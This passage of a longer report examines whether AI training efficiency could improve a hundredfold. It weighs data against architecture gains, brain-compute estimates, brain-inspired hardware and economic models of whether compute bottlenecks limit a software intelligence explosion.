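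Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and contains much synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Millidge suspects Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests.

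The amount of compute that better data saves depends heavily on the test. Text chosen to teach mathematics can greatly reduce the compute needed to pass a mathematics exam while doing little to help a model predict random web pages. One can't simply add the data gains to Gundlach and colleagues' total, because the two use different measures of performance.

Millidge based his argument mainly on experience and offered little detailed evidence. He proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. In September 2026, two researchers published such an experiment. They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset for each of seven stages between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select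 useful pages. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data had reduced the compute needed by 12.0x since 2019, or about 1.5x a year, and better model recipes had reduced it by 3.7x, or about 1.24x a year.

Together, the two saved less compute than those figures suggest. If they multiplied fully, the total would be 44x, but the experimenters measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. They still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both findings can be true because effects that add up in scores multiply in compute only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and benchmark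 scores often don't.

At 1.57x a year, a hundredfold saving would take about ten years. That rate is much slower than Ho and colleagues' 3x a year, but the comparison is rough. The experimenters used small models and a different measure of performance, and they carefully tuned only the learning rate. Some of their intermediate results also look odd. For example, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The experimenters think this is because the benchmarks reward knowledge of ordinary English web prose.

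### Why the balance may differ at the frontier

The experimenters warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research on models has aimed to fix these problems. A method that keeps a very large run from failing may save no compute in a run of 10^19 FLOP, which would have succeeded anyway.

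The data gains may shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from seeing only the most useful text. A large model can absorb much more, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", a paper Forethought cites, found that filtering helps at low compute but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, the 12.0x gain from data would be smaller at the frontier, while the 3.7x gain from model recipes might be larger. The experiment is good evidence that public datasets improved more than public model recipes for small models, but it can't establish the same for models with a million times the compute.

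Estimates from somewhat larger runs also suggest a smaller role for filtering. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Its creators claimed a compute saving of about 10x for their best dataset, but most of the commonly used datasets were within 3x of each other.

Distillation and synthetic data could add much more, and the crossed experiment included neither. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the larger BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so Epoch AI is not convinced that data accounts for all of it.

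### How much is left for architecture

Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improved compute efficiency by less than 10x in total, or about 30% a year. Among the known improvements, he allows 2x to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2x for tricks they did not test. The upper ends multiply to 9x.

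This total depends heavily on the figure used for mixture of experts. Forethought cites one study that puts its saving at 7x for a run of 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20x for a run of 10^20 FLOP. Both found that the saving grows with compute. With 7x in place of 3x, Byrnes's total becomes 21x. The higher figure would strengthen the argument that the largest gains depend on scale but weaken the argument that architecture has contributed little since the Transformer.

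The nanochat example fits Byrnes's account reasonably well. Of the 600-fold fall in cost, he credited 5x to learning algorithms and 8x to data. He gave data the largest factor because nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected set of educational pages, while GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. He also noted that the comparison used reasoning and knowledge tasks, and that educational text should help more with these than with perplexity.

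The crossed experiment, published seven months later, also started from GPT-2's recipe and a public recreation of its training data. It supports Byrnes's guess that data contributed more than algorithms. It gives less support to his total, since his factors for data and algorithms multiply to 40x and the experimenters measured a joint saving of about 15x. Both figures could be right, because the benchmarks and scale differed and Byrnes's factors for hardware and chip use were rough.

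### Methods the experiments leave out

Some of the most useful recent work lets models handle long documents and conversations. The original Transformer could in principle read text of any length, but long inputs took too much memory to be practical. A 2019 method greatly reduced the memory needed but lowered quality somewhat, and later versions recovered most of that quality. Another method, YaRN, adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to long ones with little extra training. Byrnes considers these methods very important but could not find a way to quantify their importance. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and the crossed experiment used 2,048, so neither could show much benefit from handling long inputs.

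A critic of Byrnes's post objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six of more than 40 innovations. He listed techniques from recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including dividing a network into hundreds of small experts and using a new optimiser called Muon, which he estimated gives a gain of about 2x on its own. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that many of these methods came later. The reply is fair, but it means the paper's low estimate for recent refinements does not apply to the past three years.

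Methods that companies keep secret are harder to assess. The same critic compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. By his figures, Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with about a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had followed Kaplan's inefficient rule. He found no obvious explanation in the published description. Byrnes suggested better data, since Gopher's training collection held 2.1 terabytes of books and the other two had about 0.1, but accepted that unpublished methods or better tuning could also be the cause. Whatever the cause, a leading company in 2021 seems to have had a tenfold advantage that outsiders could not explain, which is a good reason to doubt that published methods include everything the leading laboratories know.

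### Progress when compute grows slowly

A scale-dependent improvement yields larger savings only as developers increase training compute. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than scale. Kaplan's later disclosure about the Claude models of 2026 supports the same conclusion. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs may explain much of the record up to 2023, but the recent gains at Anthropic must have come largely from other sources.

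Better data and new algorithms are both possible explanations. Millidge himself thought in 2025 that true algorithmic progress was beginning to matter more, and pointed to reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's more compact form of attention and the Muon optimiser. The line between data and algorithms is also becoming less clear. One of Byrnes's readers argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it, as when AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games against itself. Tasks written for reinforcement learning would likewise be useless without the training method.

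How long better data can keep saving compute depends on the kind of data. Most of the datasets in the crossed experiment were selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting from the same archive are limited. Companies can also pay experts to write new material, but Millidge expects covering every skill this way to be slow and extremely expensive. Synthetic data has no such obvious limit, and automated researchers could test many ways of producing and filtering it, although each test would take compute.

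## The view that combining neuroscience, hardware and architecture could yield a hundredfold jump

The savings described so far came from neural networks that learn mainly by predicting enormous amounts of text. A system that learned in some other way might need far less compute, and past rates of improvement would be a poor guide to the savings from switching to it. People usually cite the human brain as evidence that such a system is possible. The knowledge needed to build one may already be spread across neuroscience, chip design and machine learning, and an AI system might be able to combine it sooner than human specialists would.

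The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Learning systems that need far less compute than today's are possible.
2. The knowledge needed to build one is scattered across fields that no single person masters.
3. An AI system could hold all of that knowledge and combine it.
4. Developers could build and test the result on chips that already exist.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Steven Byrnes and Nathan Helm-Burger, who both write about AI safety, come closest, but each rejects or leaves out part of it.

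### Who makes which claim

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from a random state. People with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which helped their ancestors survive on the savannah. Byrnes thinks existing chips are more than good enough for such a system, and guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could train one to human level from scratch.

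He supports only part of the argument about scattered knowledge. He describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 published papers, and expects researchers to find the brain's remaining tricks there quickly once they understand in outline how it works things out. But those papers belong to one field, and he expects people to combine the findings. He groups language models with search engines and programming tools, which help researchers without replacing them.

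Helm-Burger does expect AI to do the research. *A path to human autonomy* (Helm-Burger, 2024) cites how fast animals learn as evidence that deep learning is far from optimal. He credits about seven years of work with a 1,000x improvement on the original Transformer, and thinks a millionfold improvement in the next five years is plausible if AI becomes good at AI research. He presents this as a bad case that society should prepare for. He also thinks research doesn't need large blocks of compute, so existing chips would be enough. But his millionfold gain comes from a faster search for better algorithms, not specifically from combining fields. His 1,000x figure is also doubtful, since Byrnes attributes less than 10x to changes in the core algorithm since 2018.

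Sam McCandlish of Anthropic makes a weaker claim. According to 凤凰网, he expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He does not predict a hundredfold jump or mention neuroscience.

None of them argues that progress is slow because no one person knows all the relevant fields, and that claim has no clear defender. If it were true, AI would be especially well suited to the task.

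### How much compute would match the brain

The case for far more efficient learning rests mainly on comparing a human lifetime with a training run. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any task the brain can perform, given the right software. His preferred method counts signals between brain cells:

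- The brain has about 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
- Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough. He puts the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at under 10%.

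Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the same work, describes another method, which scales up estimates of the computation done by the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. An old estimate, which assumes the retina only detects edges and motion, implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Estimates based on neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight because those networks may do much more arithmetic than the task requires.

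Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that needs 10^15 FLOP per second would use about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. Kaplan put most of the Claude models of 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, which makes that figure a reasonable upper mark for comparison:

| FLOP per second to match the brain | Total over 30 years | A run of 10^26 FLOP uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 FLOP | 10,000x as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 FLOP | 100x as much |
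| 10^17 | 10^26 FLOP | the same amount |
| 10^21 | 10^30 FLOP | 10,000x less |

At Carlsmith's central estimate, the gap happens to equal the hundredfold saving in dispute. Across the range he considers plausible, the gap varies from none to 10,000x. For most Claude models, the gap is smaller than the table shows, because they used less than 10^26 FLOP, and "[i]n many cases" considerably less.

Byrnes's guess belongs near the top of the table. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022, and he puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which corresponds to a brain that needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second. His view depends on this figure, which is close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

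There is some reason to lean towards the lower figures. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need fewer. His range also has to cover both learning and thinking, since the brain does them at once, and he names learning as one of the main uncertainties.

### The gap in data

A child has heard roughly 100 million words by age 12, while a frontier language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. This gap of at least 100,000x is much larger than the gap in compute.

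Size alone can't close this gap with present methods, even though a bigger network can make do with less text and the brain has more synapses than any known model has parameters. In the longer scaling law given earlier, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the term A/N^α falls to zero for an infinitely large network, but B/D^β remains. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla (B = 410.7 and β = 0.28), this remaining excess loss is about 2.4 after 100 million tokens and about 0.09 after 10 trillion. The first figure comes from applying the formula to much less text than they used, but the difference between the two figures is too large for that to explain.

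Either children get the missing information from somewhere else, or they learn in a different way. Children also see, touch and move, and a multimodal model might need more tokens to represent this than there are text tokens in a frontier model's training set. Byrnes replies that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, reason as well as anyone else, although they receive a small fraction of the usual sensory data. This is a good reply to the view that the volume of sensory data explains human intelligence, but it is less clear how much touch and movement alone can teach.

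Learning from less data also does not necessarily take less compute. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 12 years, or 4 × 10^15 for each word heard. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 10 trillion tokens uses 10^13 per token, about 400 times less. Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with words, but the comparison suggests that people may learn from little text partly because they apply so much compute to each experience.

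Some AI systems already make the same trade, using extra computation to learn from less data. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play per game. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, which takes extra computation for every move it plays. It still did badly at some games that require long exploration. Other methods save both data and compute, but by much less than 100x. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee et al., 2026) reports that a network trained first on patterns produced by simple random rules later learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from scratch.

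### The distance to physical limits

The brain may not be the best possible learner. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that better software could increase effective compute about ten trillion-fold (10^13) before reaching physical limits. They call the work a rough research note. The estimate covers training efficiency and has two parts.

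They start from the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. They assume that training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which would put GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of a person's, its training would be 10^5 times less efficient than human learning.

They then add a factor of 10^4 to 10^12 for improvements on the brain itself. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing useful. The brain also has very little experience for its size. It evolved through blind search and had to be made of living cells, and some people learn much better than others with nearly the same design. Multiplying the two parts gives 10^9 to 10^17, with a midpoint of 10^13.

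The training runs of 2026 weaken the first part, the gap to the brain. Most Claude models used less than a thousandth of the compute that Davidson and colleagues assumed for GPT-6. If those models are about as capable as the assumed GPT-6, the gap shrinks from 10^5 to 10^2, and the total becomes 10^6 to 10^14. At the top of Carlsmith's range there is no gap, which leaves only the second part. That part rests on judgement, because no one has built a learner better than the brain and measured it. But even a remaining factor of 10^4 would allow two successive hundredfold savings, so physical limits are unlikely to prevent one.

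### Objections to the comparison

Counting only 30 years of thought leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that produced the newborn's brain. In her 2020 forecast of AI timelines, which drew on Carlsmith's work, Ajeya Cotra estimated that nervous systems performed about 10^41 FLOP over evolutionary history. By that count, the brain took far more computation to produce than any AI model.

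Byrnes replies that evolution could pass on very little information. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and only part of that describes the brain. This is strong evidence that people learn most of what they know during their lives. But a good learning rule may be short and still very hard to find. Evolution may have spent its 10^41 FLOP on that search, and a developer would have to find the rule with less compute. The 10^24 figure is a guide to the compute needed for a training run once someone has the algorithm, and it excludes the compute needed to discover that algorithm.

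Brains and GPUs also work very differently. A GPU is fastest when it multiplies large blocks of numbers for many inputs at once. In the brain, most neurons are silent at any moment, and synapses store information where it is used. A GPU has to move numbers between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors busy. As a warning, he cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than Izhikevich had, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

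Memory is a problem for Byrnes's gaming chip. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, which would fill about 1,250 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips (80 gigabytes each) or more than 4,000 gaming cards (24 gigabytes each). Byrnes can be right only if a brain-like system can store what it learns in far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses. That is possible, since groups of neurons often carry the same information, and Carlsmith lists this redundancy among the reasons his figures may be too high. But no one has yet shown that a network can discard that much and still learn like a person.

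The comparison also holds only if the two kinds of learner end up with comparable abilities. A frontier model can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, which no person can do. A model with only one person's knowledge would probably take less compute to train, so part of the hundredfold gap may be due to breadth. Byrnes says breadth matters little, because a system that learns as people do could study a new subject whenever it needed to. His test of intelligence is whether a system can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, and he wrote in 2025 that no AI was close to doing this. If present methods would need much more than 10^26 FLOP to reach such abilities, the real gap is larger than 100x. These two adjustments would change the ratio in opposite directions, and no one has measured either.

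### What neuroscience has contributed

Neuroscience helped produce at least one major architecture. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at one spot, and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with two matching kinds of unit, a design now known as a convolutional network. Yann LeCun and others later trained such networks with backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. AlexNet, a convolutional network trained in less than a week on two gaming GPUs, won the main image recognition contest of 2012 with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

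AlexNet is probably the best historical example of combining neuroscience, hardware and architecture, since it joined an idea from neuroscience to a training method from computer science and a chip built for games. It also suggests that such combinations can be limited by the available hardware and data. AlexNet came more than 30 years after Fukushima's network, and for most of that time researchers lacked fast enough chips and large enough collections of labelled images. Even an AI system with expertise in every field could not have trained something like AlexNet in 1985, although it could have described it.

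Other links between neuroscience and AI are weaker. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program stored its past experience and learned from it again, which its designers compared to the way the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, replays recent events. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique in 1992 as a piece of engineering, so neuroscience encouraged its use more than it supplied the idea.

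Comparable contributions from neuroscience to the efficiency of language models are hard to find. The Transformer's designers justified it by its accuracy and how well it ran in parallel. Adam, the Chinchilla correction and the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested came from mathematics and trial and error on artificial networks. Researchers have proposed learning rules that a brain could plausibly use instead of backpropagation, but none has matched it on large models.

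This record counts against the view, but less than it might seem to. Byrnes thinks no one yet understands how the cortex learns, and if that is right, engineers have never been able to copy it.

### What fitting designs to chips has contributed

The match between algorithms and chips has mattered more for language models. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, so it uses more of the GPU and lets developers train on far more text in the same time. The experiments at MIT found that the Transformer also needs fewer FLOP, but its speed on GPUs is a large part of why developers adopted it so quickly.

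DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a more recent example. Its designers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips could process quickly, and limited how many machines each token's data had to visit. They also used a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation (6ND). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and did no better on most tests.

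The difference is about 11x, and it came from one company's combined work on architecture and hardware. It probably overstates the gain, because Llama 3.1-405B used a lot of compute for its ability. Nearly all of the FLOP savings came from the mixture of experts. The number format and the limits on traffic made the run faster and cheaper but, like FlashAttention, did not reduce the number of operations.

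Work of this second kind soon runs into the limit on chip use described earlier. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that engineers might speed up a hasty first implementation by 20x on fixed hardware, and that another 3x might remain even many months later. Shrinking the number format also has a limit, since a number needs at least one bit. A developer whose chips already run at 40% of their theoretical speed can gain at most another 2.5x by using them more fully.

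Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the energy efficiency of chips could improve about 200x within the current technology. This improvement would not reduce the number of FLOP, and it would require new chips, so it can't support an argument that depends on existing ones.

### Neuromorphic chips and brain-inspired models

Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain in hardware. The artificial neurons in Intel's Loihi chip, for example, stay inactive until they receive a signal. In 2021, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed several years of experiments with Loihi and found that ordinary deep networks gained little or nothing from running on it. Networks designed to exploit its sparse, carefully timed signals did some tasks with orders of magnitude less energy and delay, but these were mostly small, specialised problems, very different from training a language model.

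IBM's NorthPole chip copies a different feature of the brain by placing memory next to the circuits that compute. Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported in 2023 that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. That is a large energy saving for running ordinary neural networks, but NorthPole only runs models already trained on other chips, so it does not reduce training compute.

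The brain's energy advantage may also be smaller than people assume. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If matching it takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the central figure in Carlsmith's range, a computer using the same power would have to perform 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. That is about five times the 10^13 that Davidson and colleagues give for current chips. The brain's advantage would be 500x at the top of Carlsmith's range, while at the bottom current chips would already be more efficient. If the central figure is right, most of what the brain does better must come from how it learns.

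In 2025, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a set of brain-inspired language models whose units send occasional spikes, much as neurons do. The group built the smaller model from a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that was already trained. Further training on about 150 billion tokens, around 2% of the usual amount, brought it close to the performance of ordinary open models, but the 2% leaves out the earlier training, which was most of the total. The group also reported that the model began answering more than 100 times faster when given four million tokens of input. This hundredfold gain is in inference on extremely long texts, and a more efficient form of attention contributed more to it than the spikes did.

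The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, also from 2025, has two connected modules that update at different speeds, a design based on the cortex. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which many much larger language models did worse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 32% on puzzles it had kept private. When the foundation replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five percentage points. It found that most of the performance came from repeatedly refining an answer and from training on altered copies of the puzzles. The model was efficient at one narrow task, but its brain-inspired design seems to have contributed little.

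No brain-inspired design has yet cut the compute needed to train a general language model by close to 100x. The largest reported savings are in energy use or in running trained models. These results don't rule out a large gain from a better theory of the brain.

### Scattered knowledge or missing knowledge

An AI system that has read all the published research can help most if the necessary facts are already in it. Carlsmith's project gives some support to the idea that these facts are scattered across fields. He was trained in philosophy, needed help from more than 30 experts in neuroscience, computer science and physics, and found no consensus. But he also found that some of the facts are not yet known. Neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron in a living, behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs, and they often don't know what task a group of cells is performing.

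Byrnes says that dozens of theories try to explain what the layers of the cortex do, that these theories contradict one another, and that the simulations based on them are toys. If the evidence to choose between the theories is already in the 100,000 papers, an AI system might find it. Otherwise, someone has to do new experiments on brains, which take time however fast an AI system can read. Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away.

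He may underestimate what language models can contribute. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish sees AI beginning to do more of the research on algorithms, which is well beyond what a search engine can do. But AI is better suited to that research than to neuroscience, because it requires no experiments on living brains.

Testing a learning algorithm mainly requires compute, and if Byrnes is right about the amount, a full test would need little of it. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed, so ten of them running at 40% of that would complete 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about two months. Some proposals are already specific enough to try. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen suggests that brains generalise well because they are very large relative to the amount of data they receive. He proposes training very large networks on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets,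 with unusually large training steps, and expects this to save both data and compute. A developer could test the idea on existing chips by comparing it with a well-tuned Transformer at several scales.

### Why a new method might not arrive as a jump

Even if a brain-like method eventually cuts compute use by 100x or more, its early versions might not cut it at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first useful version of a new method to need a large cluster and to be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of 1,000. Developers would then improve it and combine it with language models, so that it joined the existing trend. He notes that the core of modern language models took many years of research, though it could be explained in about 30 pages, and that the brain looks more complicated to him.

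At Carlsmith's central estimate, a method 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would need 10^27 FLOP to reach human level, ten times more than most Claude models used. Developers would have to make the method ten times more efficient to match those models' compute use, and then another 100 times more efficient to produce a hundredfold saving.

Byrnes guesses that researchers would need between 0 and 30 person-years, and at most about two years, to take a brain-like method from clearly promising to far beyond human ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* supports this guess with the history of language models. He thinks researchers who take up a new method soon come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, and the small gains he finds since the Transformer fit that pattern. He expects a brain-like method to improve even faster, because it would not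 depend on huge datasets and each experiment would be small. He does not consider the analogy strong evidence, and he concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in potentially lucrative technologies.

His case for fast progress depends on his low estimate of the compute required. If early versions need only 10^22 FLOP, a small team could run many full tests in a year. If they need 10^27, each full test would take more compute than training a frontier model, and researchers would have to rely on small experiments whose results may not hold at scale.

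## The view that experiments limit the pace

Automated researchers could propose far more ideas than people do, but they would still have to test them. In machine learning that usually means training a model and measuring its performance, which takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A company that gained a million AI researchers overnight would still have the same chips, and each researcher would get a tiny share of them. On this view, a hundredfold saving may well exist, but finding it would take more experiments than a fixed stock of chips can run in a few months.

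### How far labour can replace compute

Extra researchers can make better use of scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully, fixing bugs before a run starts and stopping failing runs early. People disagree mainly about how much this helps, which they model with two standard formulas from economics.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, uses a power function:

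speed of algorithmic progress = L^0.55 · K^0.45

L, the labour uplift, is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it. K is experiment compute relative to today. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. A labour uplift of 4x with no extra compute gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1x. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He also finds labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would change the 2.1x to 2.6x or 1.5x. More labour always helps in this formula, but with diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.55 and no extra compute, progress ten times as fast takes about 66 times the labour. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30x.

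The other formula is a constant-elasticity function, which Tom Davidson applies to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

speed = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into a power function. If ρ is negative, a shortage of compute puts a ceiling on speed. When K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and speed approaches the ceiling, α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32x, and AI researchers could not exceed it without more chips, however many there were or however clever they were.

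With compute fixed and α = 0.5, the two formulas give these speeds:

| Labour | Power function (exponents of 0.5) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
| 100x | 10x | 6.0x | 3.9x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 10x | 4.9x |
| 1,000,000x | 1,000x | 24x | 5.6x |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32x | 5.7x |

The formulas give nearly the same result for a tenfold increase in labour but very different results for a millionfold increase. Today's evidence about AI assistance comes from small increases, at the top of the table, so it can't show which formula is right for the larger ones.

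A ceiling on speed does not by itself rule out a quick hundredfold saving. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a 100x gain takes 4.2 years. Progress 5.7 times as fast would get there in about nine months, and progress 32 times as fast in about seven weeks. Both of these shorter times assume that the higher speed lasts, but improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

### Whether progress would speed itself up

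Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describe this difficulty with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research input to date doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last.

When AI systems do the research, doubling efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many of them. At r = 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, so doublings keep coming at the same interval. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. The latter case would be a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that speeds itself up on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling multiplies the interval by 2^(1/r − 1), so the interval grows by 35% if r is 0.7 and shrinks by 37%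 if r is 3.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs two papers for the first doubling. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second needs six papers from two researchers, which takes three months, and the third needs 18 from four, which takes four and a half. Seven doublings, or 128x, would take more than five years. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the intervals shrink from 2 months to 1.5 and then to 1.1, and seven doublings take about seven months.

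Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency in a field with the growth in the number of people working on it. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of experience that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints. Eth and Davidson raise these values to allow for post-training and new capabilities, and guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

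But experiment compute was growing throughout the period these estimates cover. If the extra compute produced part of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. With hardware held constant, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. That range extends both below and above 1, so they can't say with confidence whether progress on fixed chips would speed up or slow down.

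### The case for an early stop

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a software-only acceleration to slow down soon. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they accept that such an acceleration would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they think experiments are also essential. Of the software fields they considered, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at about 3x to 4x a year. They infer that experiments matter, although they admit that this doesn't show how well thinking could replace experiments.

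For ρ, they use an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, the last column of the table. They conclude that any software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Erdil and Barnett do not show the calculation, but the constant-elasticity function gives a similar result. Labour's share is the percentage by which speed rises when labour rises by 1%. With α = 0.5 and compute fixed, it equals L^ρ/(1 + L^ρ), where L is labour relative to its starting level. With ρ = −0.4, the share falls from 0.5 to 0.28 once labour has grown tenfold and to 0.14 after a hundredfold increase. The value of r falls in proportion to this share, so if r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after labour has grown only 2.3x.

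With the milder value of ρ = −0.2, an r that starts at 1.2 still falls below 1 after only a 5.4x increase in labour. If r starts at 3, progress keeps accelerating until labour has grown about 3,000x. The claim that acceleration stops early therefore depends as much on the starting value of r as on ρ. Even if the claim holds, progress continues after that point, at a falling rate that may still be well above today's.

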